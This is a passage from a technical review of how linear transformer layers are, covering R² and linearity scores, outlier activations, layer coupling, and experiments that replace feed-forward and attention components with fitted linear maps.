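| GPT-2, FFN 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, FFN 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, FFN 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, FFN 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| llama-160m, FFN 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |
| Pythia-160m, FFN 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |

The highest R² in the survey, 0.996, comes from fitting a matrix to an FFN, yet that matrix predicts the FFN's typical output coordinate very badly. Nearly all of the variance it explains lies in one direction. FFN 0 of Pythia-160m has a lower R² but is much closer to linear in the usual sense.

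Outlier dimensions are the likely cause. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) describes their most extreme form, massive activations. A few coordinates, the same ones for almost any text, reach up to thousands of times the median value, mostly at the first token of a sequence. They appear within the first few layers and then stay nearly constant. Researchers disagree about whether models need them. Vemula trained models with a separate protected channel for the final answer, and the outliers appeared in that channel too, which suggests they have a function.

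In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) attribute the outliers to early FFNs. This could explain the effective ranks of 1. To predict a huge, nearly fixed vector at the first token, a matrix only needs to separate first tokens from the rest and write in one direction. Whipp cut the text into sequences of 128 tokens, so the data contained many first tokens. If this explanation is right, we can learn very little from the 0.996 about what GPT-2's FFN 2 does with ordinary words.

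Models differ in how much of their hidden-state variance lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan measured the strongest direction's share in the middle layer as 97% in GPT-2, 93% in Pythia-160M, 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 70% in Gemma-2-9B. Salfati likewise found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after an early layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a similar contrast between two other models. Qwen2.5-1.5B has activations of around 8,000, and one or two directions account for 50 to 90% of its variance at the affected depths. In Llama-3-8B, the largest activations reach only 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of directions to account for the same share.

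Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state from a small number of learned directions, but their calculation applies to any score based on variance. Let $w$ be the strongest direction's share of the variance. The unexplained fraction of the total is then

$$w \times (\text{unexplained fraction along it}) + (1-w) \times (\text{unexplained fraction elsewhere})$$

If a fraction $w$ of the variance lies along the strongest direction and the error there is negligible, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is $1/(1-w)$ times the unexplained fraction of the total. One set of autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the strongest direction.

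The linearity score has the same weakness. Suppose one direction holds 97% of the variance of the output states, as in the middle of GPT-2, and a matrix predicts that direction perfectly because it hardly changes between layers. A linearity score of 0.99 would then leave a third of the variance in the other 767 directions unexplained. The dominant direction also adds to the inflation from small updates, because even an update that greatly changed the other directions would be small relative to the whole state.

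Outliers can also lower a score if the fit is poor on them, because a token with a hundred times the usual norm counts as much in a sum of squares as ten thousand ordinary tokens. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that the first token of a sample and a few others have norms ten to a hundred times larger than the rest. They are fewer than one token in a thousand, but they account for practically all of the autoencoder's error in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B.

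Leaving out the first token is easy but does not always work. Delisle and Tan found that it reduced the strongest direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For a model like Qwen, one can instead remove the strongest direction and score what is left, or report the per-feature median.

Whipp defends the high score of GPT-2's FFN 2 by arguing that the dominant direction is the one that matters downstream, and cites a perplexity increase of only 0.77 points. In the detailed results, however, that figure belongs to FFN 1. But in llama-160m, where FFN 3's R² of 0.98 also comes from a few outlier directions, replacing that layer raised perplexity by 40 points, which is evidence against Whipp's argument.

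Later layers also appear to make little direct use of these coordinates. In each of four Llama and Qwen models, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, found 5 to 10 coordinates that ever exceed five times the median size. The matrices that take in the hidden state for the FFN and for most of attention respond unusually weakly to these coordinates, though both components keep adding to them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this read-blindness. A replacement map must still approximate the massive values, because earlier work cited by Vemula found that a model collapses when just the largest few are set to zero. But most of what later layers take from the hidden state lies in the other coordinates, which barely affect the score.

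### Fits that stop too soon

Many researchers train a linear map by gradient descent instead of solving for it exactly. When Whipp did this for FFN 1 of GPT-2, the map had an R² of about 0.25 after 3,000 steps. The exact solution for the same FFN has an R² of 0.95.

The cause is the uneven spread of the input vectors. Suppose their variance is a thousand times larger along one direction than along another. The step size must be small enough for the first direction, or the fit diverges, but then each step shrinks the error along the second direction by only about a thousandth. For this FFN, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance, called the condition number, is about 30 million. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) gives 10 million to 100 million as typical of transformer activations. Whipp estimates that fitting the plain linear map takes about 50,000 steps, though an exact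 solution is easy to compute at this size.

Stopping training early makes an FFN look less linear than it is, and it can also distort comparisons between maps. Whipp's map with the product branch reached the exact linear score in about 3,000 steps because its structure happened to suit gradient descent better. Comparing it with a plain linear map stopped at a score of 0.25 would have made the FFN appear to do a lot of multiplication, although the branch can detect hardly any.

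### An update without its own scale

Mussabayev and Mussabayev's printed formula for the update score omits the division by the update's norm, which makes it equal to the ordinary linearity score, as shown earlier. It also wrongly divides each set of states by its own norm before subtracting. If a layer doubles every state, the two sets are identical after this division and their difference is zero, although the layer's real update is as large as its input. The package by Razzhigaev and colleagues, on which *MLLM-Microscope* builds, subtracts the states first, so the reported numbers may be free of both errors.

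Mussabayev and Mussabayev conclude from the second score that layers contribute surprisingly little to the residual stream in models that accept images. This interpretation is doubtful in either case, because a correct update score measures how well a matrix predicts the update, and a large update can be just as predictable as a small one. To measure a layer's contribution, one has to compare the norms of the update and the state.

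### The affinity score

*From Alexnet to Transformers* (Bouniot, Redko and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of linearity that doesn't rely on regression. It is an affinity score for activation functions in image-recognition networks, and it uses optimal transport, the theory of how to move one set of points onto another most efficiently.

The calculation starts with the vectors $X$ before the activation function and $Y$ after it. An affine map $T$ shifts and stretches the cloud $X$ until it has the same mean and covariance as $Y$. (The covariance describes how much the coordinates vary, separately and together.) Of all the affine maps that do this, $T$ is the one that moves the points least. The score then compares the two clouds:

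$$\text{affinity score} = 1 - \frac{W_2(T(X),\, Y)}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_Y}}$$

$W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root mean square distance the points can travel to move one cloud onto the other. $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_Y$ is the total variance of $Y$, and the denominator is the largest value $W_2$ can take. An activation function that only shifts and stretches its inputs scores 1.

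The score depends on the inputs as well as on the function. For example, ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, is exactly linear when all its inputs are positive. Bouniot and colleagues found that image networks tended to become more linear by this measure until 2020, when vision transformers reversed the trend. They also found scores close to 1 for activation functions placed directly after a residual connection.

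They prefer their score to R² partly because R² has no lower limit. That is true on held-out data, but a least-squares affine fit always has an R² of at least 0 on the data it was fitted to. The two measures do behave differently, with a correlation of 0.85 in one family of networks, −0.48 in another and 0.14 on average.

One reason is that the affinity score compares the clouds as wholes and does not depend on whether each point ends up in the right place. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each input $x$ is mapped to $2|x| - 1$. The outputs are also spread evenly between −1 and 1, so $T$ leaves the inputs where they are, the distance is 0 and the affinity score is its maximum of 1. Yet the best straight line through the input-output pairs is flat, and R² is 0.

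This cannot happen with an increasing function of one number, and most activation functions are close to that, but it could happen with a whole FFN or layer. R² is therefore safer for those, because it compares every predicted vector with the vector the model produced. The affinity score also depends on a covariance estimate, which becomes unreliable when there are fewer samples than coordinates. Bouniot and colleagues had to use a statistical correction called shrinkage to keep the score stable.

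### What to report with a linearity score

A reader can judge a linearity score only if the researchers also state the following:

- which map they fitted (a whole layer, an FFN or an activation function), and whether the target was the next state or the update. For a next state, the score for plain copying belongs beside it.
- the text, the number of tokens and coordinates, and whether the score comes from held-out tokens.
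- how they found the matrix, including any penalty, and whether they centred the data. Salfati and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* both measure errors against uncentred vectors, so a fixed vector shared by all tokens can raise their scores.
- what they did with first tokens and massive activations, how much variance the strongest direction holds, and the median per-feature R².
- how much the loss or perplexity rises when the fitted map takes the place of the original component.

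## How linearity changes during training

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then often fine-tune it on a narrower task. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that linearity fell during pretraining and rose during fine-tuning, although they used a different score for each stage.

### Pretraining

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Razzhigaev and colleagues computed linearity scores at successive checkpoints of several open models and of small models of their own. The average score across layers fell gradually in every model.

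Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes layers less linear, but they published this trend only for the linearity score. Given the identity between the two scores, a layer's linearity score can fall either because a matrix predicts its update less accurately or because the update grows relative to the state. Larger updates could therefore also explain the trend.

Several later measurements point to larger updates. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* that the layers of an untrained model all add updates of about the same length, so each update is a smaller share of the growing hidden state. In most trained models, the length of the hidden state grows exponentially with depth. If every layer lengthens the state by 10%, each layer's update must be at least 9% as long as its output, at any depth.

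Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact layer Jacobians for the open model OLMo 3 7B at three points in pretraining. Before training, the Jacobians of nearly all layers were close to the identity matrix, so a small change in the input passed through the layer almost unchanged. Training moved the Jacobians away from the identity, mostly in the early and middle layers. They also measured the overlap between the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most and the 64 output directions in which it responds. This overlap is 1 for the identity. It fell from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle layers but only from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late ones. They gave each layer a single token at a time, so these measurements leave out the mixing of information between tokens.

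The last layer also changes a lot during training. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) measured each layer's displacement of the hidden state as $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the states before and after the layer. In Pythia 1B, the last layer's displacement exceeded the previous layer's by 0.01 after a fifth of pretraining and by 0.11 at the end. The gap also grew steadily in Pythia 12B and two OLMo models.

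These results don't establish whether the updates themselves become less linear during training. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* argues that the linearity of FFNs is learned, but Whipp compared finished models rather than checkpoints from training. Measuring the linearity of each layer's update at successive checkpoints would answer the question, but none of these studies reports such measurements.

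### Fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Razzhigaev and colleagues reported the update linearity score. They trained seven models on three tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and on reward modelling, in which a model learns to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer. They treated each SuperGLUE task (MultiRC, BoolQ and CB) as a two-way classification of a text. For BoolQ, the text contains a passage and a question about it, and the two classes are yes and no. The score rose in all 28 cases, by the following amounts:

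| Model | MultiRC | BoolQ | CB | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.085 | 0.217 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.055 | 0.382 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.061 | 0.356 | 0.066 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.141 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.194 |
| GPT-2 | 0.085 | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.092 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.049 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.085 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.038 |

The direction of the change in score is consistent, but its size varies a lot. Training on BoolQ raised the score of OPT-1.3B by 0.382 and that of GPT-2 Large by only 0.023. The smallest gain, 0.004 for GPT-2 on CB, is hardly larger than the spread of 0.003 between runs.

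It is unclear why fine-tuning raised the linearity scores of these seven models. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fine-tuning lets a model adapt to FFNs that are already frozen linear maps, but these seven models kept all their non-linear components. A classifier produces only one answer for a whole text, so it may need less non-linear processing than a model that predicts every token. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have enlarged a few coordinates that a matrix predicts well. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no control in which the same models continued training on ordinary text. Fine-tuning also may not reverse the pretraining trend, because the update linearity score may not have fallen during pretraining.

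### A penalty on changes between layers

Razzhigaev and colleagues also changed pretraining itself. They added a regulariser, which is an extra penalty in the loss, for every change of direction between adjacent hidden states:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_\ell \bigl(1 - \cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell-1})\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero if every layer leaves the direction of the state unchanged. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.5$ and, for comparison, included a penalty on the squared distance $\lVert h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}\rVert^2$. The models used the Mistral architecture, had 150 or 650 million parameters, and were trained on two small, clean collections of text, TinyStories and Tiny-textbooks. GPT-4 then graded stories the models wrote.

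| Model | Penalty | SuperGLUE mean | Mean story grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | none | 41.10 | 4.86 |
| 150M | squared distance, λ = 0.5 | 41.64 | 5.14 |
| 150M | squared distance, λ = 2 | 40.64 | 5.17 |
| 150M | cosine, λ = 0.5 | 42.78 | 5.44 |
| 650M | none | 43.33 | 5.39 |
| 650M | cosine, λ = 0.5 | 46.06 | 6.08 |

The SuperGLUE gains are weak evidence. Many of the tests have two possible answers per question, so guessing would score about 50%, and the models rarely did much better. MultiRC alone accounts for about 60% of the smaller model's gain. The story grades are more convincing because they rose for grammar, creativity, consistency and plot in both models. But Razzhigaev and colleagues give no results from repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of either gain is due to chance.

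A penalty that keeps neighbouring states close lowered linearity at every layer, although it might be expected to raise it. According to the paper's conclusion, this result refers to update linearity, the score computed without the residual. The abstract presents lower linearity as the purpose of the penalty, whereas the main text calls the outcome contradictory. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the model may compensate for the greater similarity of its states by amplifying its non-linear processing, a hypothesis they say needs further work.

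The identity shows that the result is consistent and can occur without any amplification. Suppose a layer's output states have a total variance of 100 and its updates have a variance of 4, of which a matrix predicts 3. The update linearity score is 0.75 and the linearity score is 0.99. Now suppose the penalty removes 2 units of the predictable variance. The updates then have a variance of 2, half of it predictable, so the update linearity score falls to 0.5. The unpredictable variance is still 1, and the linearity score stays at 0.99.

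The predictable part might shrink first because consecutive linear steps can merge into one, which makes some of them easier for a model to do without than non-linear steps. This is also only a hypothesis. Measuring the size of the updates with and without the penalty would help to test it, because multiplying their variance by one minus the update linearity score gives the size of the non-linear part. The cosine penalty does not guarantee smaller updates, since it ignores changes in a state's length.

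Shibata and colleagues tested almost the same regulariser with better controls. Their regulariser is a weighted average of the displacements of all layers. With equal weights, it is the cosine penalty divided by twice the number of layers. They trained Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. In a 170-million-parameter model, equal weights raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 47.5 to 48.3, and concentrating the weights on the last layers raised it to 48.5.

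When the comparison between no penalty and the concentrated weights was repeated with ten random seeds, the average gain was 0.41 points (p = 0.034), less than half the gain in the original pair of runs. In three of the ten pairs, the model without the penalty did better. Single runs with 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters gained 0.4 and 0.6 points, so this kind of penalty seems to help a little at larger scales too.

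Shibata and colleagues attribute the benefit to a better distribution of computation, with less in the last layer and more in the middle ones. The run with equal weights does not fit this explanation well, because it gained nearly as much even though the penalty reduced the displacement of layers 4 to 8 from 0.055–0.095 to less than 0.02. Shibata and colleagues did not compute linearity scores, so the evidence for the unexpected fall in linearity still comes from the two small Mistral-style models.

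### Coupling between layers

A linearity score describes one layer at a time. Aubry and colleagues tested whether different layers act on the same directions. They used the Jacobian of each layer's update, $J_\ell$, which leaves out the copy of the old state. Its singular value decomposition is $J_\ell = U_\ell S_\ell V_\ell^\top$, where $V_\ell$ contains the input directions, $U_\ell$ the output directions and $S_\ell$ the strengths.

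To compare layer $\ell$ with another layer $m$, they described $J_\ell$ in terms of the $K$ strongest directions of layer $m$:

$$A = U_m^\top J_\ell V_m, \qquad \text{coupling} = 1 - \frac{\lVert A - S_\ell\rVert}{s_1 + \dots + s_K}$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are the $K$ largest strengths of layer $\ell$. If both layers have the same strongest directions in the same order, $A$ equals $S_\ell$ and the coupling is 1. If $J_\ell$ triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, but layer $m$ acts most strongly on the second, then $A$ has the strengths in reverse order and the coupling is $1 - \sqrt{8}/4 \approx 0.29$.

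Aubry and colleagues found coupling in trained models but not in untrained ones. Coupling rose throughout pretraining in Pythia 6.9B and 12B, especially between neighbouring layers. Across more than 30 open models, average coupling accounted for 80% of the variance in scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks.

Some of that correlation may come from model width, because unrelated layers get a higher coupling in wider models, and wider models also tend to do better on benchmarks. If $A$ is close to zero and all $K$ strengths are equal, the formula gives $1 - 1/\sqrt{K}$. For the correlation, Aubry and colleagues set $K$ to a tenth of the number of coordinates, so two unrelated layers would get about 0.89 in a model with 768 coordinates and 0.97 in one with 8,192. Width alone predicted the benchmark scores less well than coupling did, so it probably doesn't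 explain the whole correlation. The growth during Pythia's training is safer evidence, because a model's width doesn't change during training.

The same measure can compare two tokens, which is the closest it comes to testing linearity. If a layer applied one affine map to every token, its Jacobian would be the same everywhere and perfectly coupled across tokens. Aubry and colleagues found strong coupling between the Jacobians that describe each token's effect on its own update. But coupled Jacobians can still amplify the same direction by different amounts, such as tenfold for one token and twofold for another, which no single affine map can do. Coupling across tokens can therefore increase with training while linearity scores fall.

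Coupled layers also do not necessarily feed into each other. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the directions in which one layer's update responds most and those to which the next layer's update is most sensitive. In OLMo 3 7B, the overlap was at chance level (0.016) before training and reached only 0.06 afterwards. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.019.

### Straighter paths

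Aubry and colleagues report a second trend, which they call linearity. The path that a token's hidden states trace through the layers becomes straighter with training. To measure this, they scale each layer's update to length 1, join the updates end to end, and divide the number of layers by the distance from start to finish. A straight path scores 1, and more crooked paths score higher. The average was 6.54 for untrained models and 4.25 for trained ones.

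Even the trained paths are far from straight. In a model with 32 layers, a path whose updates were all at right angles to each other would score $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$. A score of 4.25 means the average cosine between two updates is only about 0.025.

Aubry and colleagues show that coupling could produce straight paths under certain assumptions. One is that the directions in which each update responds are the same as the directions it is sensitive to, so $U_\ell$ and $V_\ell$ are equal. This assumption looks doubtful for Llama 3.1 8B, where Fernando and Guitchounts found that the two sets of directions overlap by less than about 0.2 at every layer.

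Paths can become straighter while linearity scores fall, because straightness describes one token's path through many layers, while the linearity score compares many tokens at one layer. Suppose every layer rotates the plane by 90 degrees. Each layer is exactly linear, but the point (1, 0) moves in a square and returns to its start after four layers. Now suppose every layer instead keeps a state's direction and adds the square of its length to its length. Every path is straight, but the layers are not linear, because they send (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (2, 0) to (6, 0). A linear map that sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) would send (2, 0) to (4, 0).

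Other researchers study a different path, from one token's state to the next within a single layer. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that this path became smoother in the middle layers of Pythia during pretraining, and *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also found the most straightening in the middle layers. In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King (2026) found that the curvature of recent context correlated with the uncertainty of the next-token prediction in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, and that this correlation emerged during training. Penalizing curved paths made predictions slightly more certain without worsening validation loss.

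## Replacing layers with linear maps

In a replacement experiment, researchers fit a matrix to one component (a whole layer, an FFN or an attention component), put it in the component's place and compare the model's perplexity or benchmark accuracy with the original's. This measures how well the model still works with the matrix inside it, whereas a fit score measures how closely the matrix reproduces the component's output.

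The two measurements can disagree because R² weighs errors by their squared size, whereas the loss depends on how much the errors change the output of the later layers. Suppose those layers compute 100a + b from two coordinates a and b. An error of 0.01 in a changes the result by 1, while an error of 0.5 in b changes it by only 0.5, even though the square of the error in b is 2,500 times larger.

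In the last FFN of Mistral 7B, Salfati found a clear case of a better fit doing more harm. Deleting the FFN, which is the same as replacing its output with zero, raised perplexity by 3.05 points. Replacing its output with the average raised perplexity by 4.51 points, even though the average has the smallest squared error of any constant vector on the text it comes from.

Deletion is a linear replacement with a matrix of zeros, so it is the natural control. If a fitted matrix does no better than deletion, the experiment provides no evidence that the matrix captured anything the model needs.

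### Pruning by linearity

Razzhigaev and colleagues removed layers in order of their linearity scores, starting with the most linear. Removing a few layers did not raise perplexity on WikiText much. Perplexity rose less when they replaced the removed layers with linear maps and then trained the maps to reproduce the original hidden states. They fitted and trained the maps on TinyStories. They also tested OPT-1.3B on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions. They caution that the method may not work for larger models or other domains.

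A high linearity score is a better reason to replace a layer with a linear map than to delete it. A layer that rotated every state by 90 degrees would have a perfect linearity score, but deleting it would leave every state pointing in the wrong direction. The relevant score for deletion is the copying score, which is high only if the layer changes the state little. The two scores are close when updates are small, which may be why pruning by linearity worked for a few layers.

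### Feed-forward networks in six models

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Peter Balogh replaced FFNs with matrices, one at a time, in two GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. Balogh fitted each matrix by ridge regression on 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on other parts of the collection. The table shows the FFNs whose replacement caused the smallest and largest increases in perplexity. FFN 0 is again in the first layer.

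| Model | FFNs tested | Cheapest | Costliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | FFN 8, +1.6% | FFN 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | FFN 5, +0.38% | FFN 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | FFN 5, +8.6% | FFN 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | FFN 12, +3.1% | FFN 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | FFN 6, +7.4% | FFN 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | FFN 10, +1.9% | FFN 0, +513% |

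Replacing an FFN with a linear map did little harm in almost every layer of the GPT-2 models. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of FFNs 7 to 15 degraded performance by less than 4%, but the first FFN was indispensable. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers where the degradation is below 4%, but this does not hold for the few FFNs tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B.

How much replacing a layer degrades the model does not closely follow the layer's fit score. FFNs 2 and 5 of Pythia-160M had similar R² values in Whipp's survey (0.66 and 0.74), but replacing FFN 2 degraded the model almost 14 times as much as replacing FFN 5.

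Balogh suggests that replacing Pythia's FFNs does more harm because they run in parallel with attention, which leaves them more of the non-linear computation. The comparison can't establish this, because the families also differ in how they encode positions and in their training data. The small number of tokens may exaggerate the harm in wide models. The approximation given earlier for held-out fits implies that chance patterns add about 11% to the squared error in GPT-2 Medium, which has 1,024 coordinates, and about 34% in Pythia-2.8B, which has 2,560. This is far too little to explain an increase of 513%.

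### A gate between matrix and network

An FFN's non-linearity might matter for only some tokens. To test this, Balogh trained a gate for each FFN that sends each token's input to either the matrix or the original FFN, based on that input. The simplest gate is a logistic regression, with one weight per coordinate and one constant.

The training data for the gate came from running the model twice, once with the FFN and once with the matrix. For each token, the cost of going linear is

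$$\delta = \text{loss with the matrix} - \text{loss with the FFN}$$

Balogh normally labelled tokens with a δ at or below the median as suitable for the matrix and the rest as needing the FFN. In the GPT-2 models, the resulting gates sent 25 to 56% of tokens to the matrix, with an average of 39.9% in GPT-2 Medium, and raised perplexity by less than 1% per layer.

The labels split the tokens in half by design, so a gate that learned them perfectly would send about half of all tokens to the matrix in any model. These percentages therefore don't measure the share of tokens that need no non-linearity. The perplexity changes also apply to only one gated layer at a time. Balogh estimates that using all 23 gates of GPT-2 Medium together would cut the model's arithmetic by about 21%, but reports no perplexity for that setup.

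The gates worked even though they barely separated the two groups of tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.61. AUC is the probability that a gate ranks a random token from one group above a random token from the other, so 0.5 is chance. An inaccurate gate can still work if most of its mistakes barely affect the model's predictions. At FFN 12, the median δ was 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45, so the matrix cut the probability of the correct next token by more than a third for one token in twenty.

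With the best of four gates, perplexity fell below the original model's at 4 of the 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium, by at most 0.10%, and at 11 of the 36 in GPT-2 Large, by at most 0.25%. These differences are so small that chance, together with the choice of the best gate, could account for many of them.

### Which tokens need the non-linearity

The gate's weights correlated with whether a token was a function word, such as "the" or "of". Balogh first took this to mean that function words need non-linear processing, but further tests contradicted that interpretation. Thirteen properties of each token, including its frequency, part of speech and position, explained only 0.2% of the variance in δ at FFN 1, 1.3% at FFN 12 and 0.8% at FFN 23.

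Balogh also listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the non-linearity of FFN 12. Each occurred at least ten times in one part of WikiText-103, with an average δ above 0.05. Of the 149 that occurred again in another part, only 47 still met the threshold, and the matrix now did better than the FFN for 40. The correlation between the old and new averages was 0.04. On LAMBADA, a test based on passages from novels, the correlation was −0.06, and only 22 of the 100 tokens found there still met the threshold.

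These results are good evidence against routing tokens by a fixed list, but weaker evidence that a token's identity has no effect. Because δ is so skewed, one or two extreme values can raise a token's ten-occurrence average above the threshold, and that average will usually be lower on new text. The list also leaves out all tokens with low averages, which tends to reduce any correlation.

Balogh concludes that context determines where non-linearity matters. In support, at FFN 23 a gate that used only what earlier layers had added to a token's embedding reached an AUC of 0.605, compared with 0.567 for the embedding alone and 0.609 for the full input. But token type reached 0.607, almost matching the full input, and at FFN 1 all the gates were close to chance. Context probably matters more than identity in the last layer, but neither predicts δ well.

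### Are some feed-forward networks harmful?

Balogh makes the stronger claim that FFNs 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium are "actively harmful", based on replacing all four with fixed matrices and fine-tuning the rest of the model on 117.9 million tokens of Wikipedia text. All changes in the table are relative to the original model's perplexity.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | WikiText-103 | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
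| four matrices, no fine-tuning | +17.9% | +36.7% |
| four matrices, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning | −10.2% | +38.6% |
| four matrices, longer fine-tuning | −13.5% | not reported |
| original FFNs, fine-tuned | −14.8% | not reported |
| matrices and FFNs mixed by gates | −17.3% | +19.7% |

The 10.2% improvement comes mainly from fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which lowers perplexity on Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning the original model, with all its FFNs, gave a larger improvement of 14.8%. Even after longer training, the model with four matrices had a perplexity about 1.5% higher than this control, so the four FFNs they replaced were slightly useful.

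The best version beat the control by about 3%. To build it, Balogh froze the fine-tuned model and trained gates for another 3,000 steps to mix each matrix with its FFN. But the FFNs had an average weight of 0.356, so this version still relied on their non-linearity. It also had components that the control lacked. The result suggests that a second, linear path can help a model, but confirming even that would require repeated runs and a control with similar additions.

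Nearly all of the 38.6% loss on LAMBADA was there before any fine-tuning, although Balogh attributes it to the fine-tuning on Wikipedia. The matrices themselves did about twice as much damage on fiction as on Wikipedia, which supplied the text used to fit them.

In a smaller experiment, Balogh replaced FFNs one after another and fine-tuned the rest for 50 steps after each replacement. With five replaced, perplexity was back at its original value of 27.17, and Balogh concludes that these five can be replaced without raising perplexity. This comparison, too, is between a fine-tuned model and one that was not fine-tuned. With twelve replaced, perplexity was 72% above the original even after a final round of training.

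### Attention as a linear map

*Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) replaces attention components, rather than FFNs, with linear maps to make models faster. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, but the linear map receives only the current token's vector. If performance drops only slightly after the replacement, the model can do without that information at that layer.

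They fitted each replacement to 256 text samples from C4, a collection of web pages. With $x$ and $y$ as a token's input and output, the best affine map has a closed form:

$$\hat y = Wx + b, \qquad W = C_{YX}\, C_{XX}^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar y - W\bar x$$

$C_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $C_{YX}$ contains the covariances between outputs and inputs, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average input and output. This is an ordinary least-squares fit, so it requires no training.

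To choose which components to replace, Erdogan and colleagues used canonical correlations. One first finds the input direction and the output direction whose values correlate most strongly across tokens, and calls this correlation $\rho_1$. The next pair of directions must be uncorrelated with the first and has correlation $\rho_2$, and so on. For inputs and outputs with $h$ coordinates, they proved that

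$$1 - R^2 \le \sum_{i=1}^{h} (1 - \rho_i^2)$$

Their proof first shows that the error is exactly a weighted average:

$$1 - R^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\,(1 - \rho_i^2)$$

The weight $w_i$ is the share of the output variance along the $i$-th of $h$ perpendicular directions, so the weights add up to 1. Replacing every weight with 1 gives the bound.

The bound is very loose. If a component's 4,096 squared canonical correlations were all 0.99, the error would be 0.01 but the bound would be about 41, even though the error can never exceed 1. The error is a weighted average of the terms $1 - \rho_i^2$, so the largest term, $1 - \rho_h^2$, where $\rho_h$ is the smallest correlation, would be a tighter bound in every case. The sum of the terms is still usable for ranking components, because it counts all directions equally and so a few outlier dimensions can't dominate it as they can dominate R².

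Erdogan and colleagues' algorithm calculates the correlations for the attention output plus its input, not for the output alone. A component that adds little to its input will therefore tend to rank as easy to linearise, whatever it computes. Small updates raise the linearity score for the same reason.

The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The control deletes attention components. Speed is how fast the model generates text with the matrices, relative to the original model.

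| Model | Attention components replaced | Original | Deletion | Matrices | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8 of 32 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 1.20× |
| Mistral-7B | 12 of 32 | 70.2 | 66.5 | 68.3 | 1.27× |
| Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 | 70.2 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 1.37× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 70.2 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 1.17× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 1.25× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 70.2 | 55.2 | 62.5 | 1.37× |
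| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 of 32 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 62.4 | 1.32× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 of 32 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 56.8 | 1.42× |
| Llama-3.1-70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 32 of 80 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 1.24× |
| Llama-3.1-70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 54 of 80 | 76.0 | 48.3 | 65.4 | 1.44× |

According to the abstract, replacing 12 attention components with matrices sped up the DeepSeek model by 32% and reduced accuracy by less than 1%, but the paper's table shows a drop of 1.2 points. The replacements also save memory, because a model normally stores data about every earlier token for each attention component, and a matrix doesn't need that data. Replacing 12 of the 32 components reduces this storage by 37.5%.

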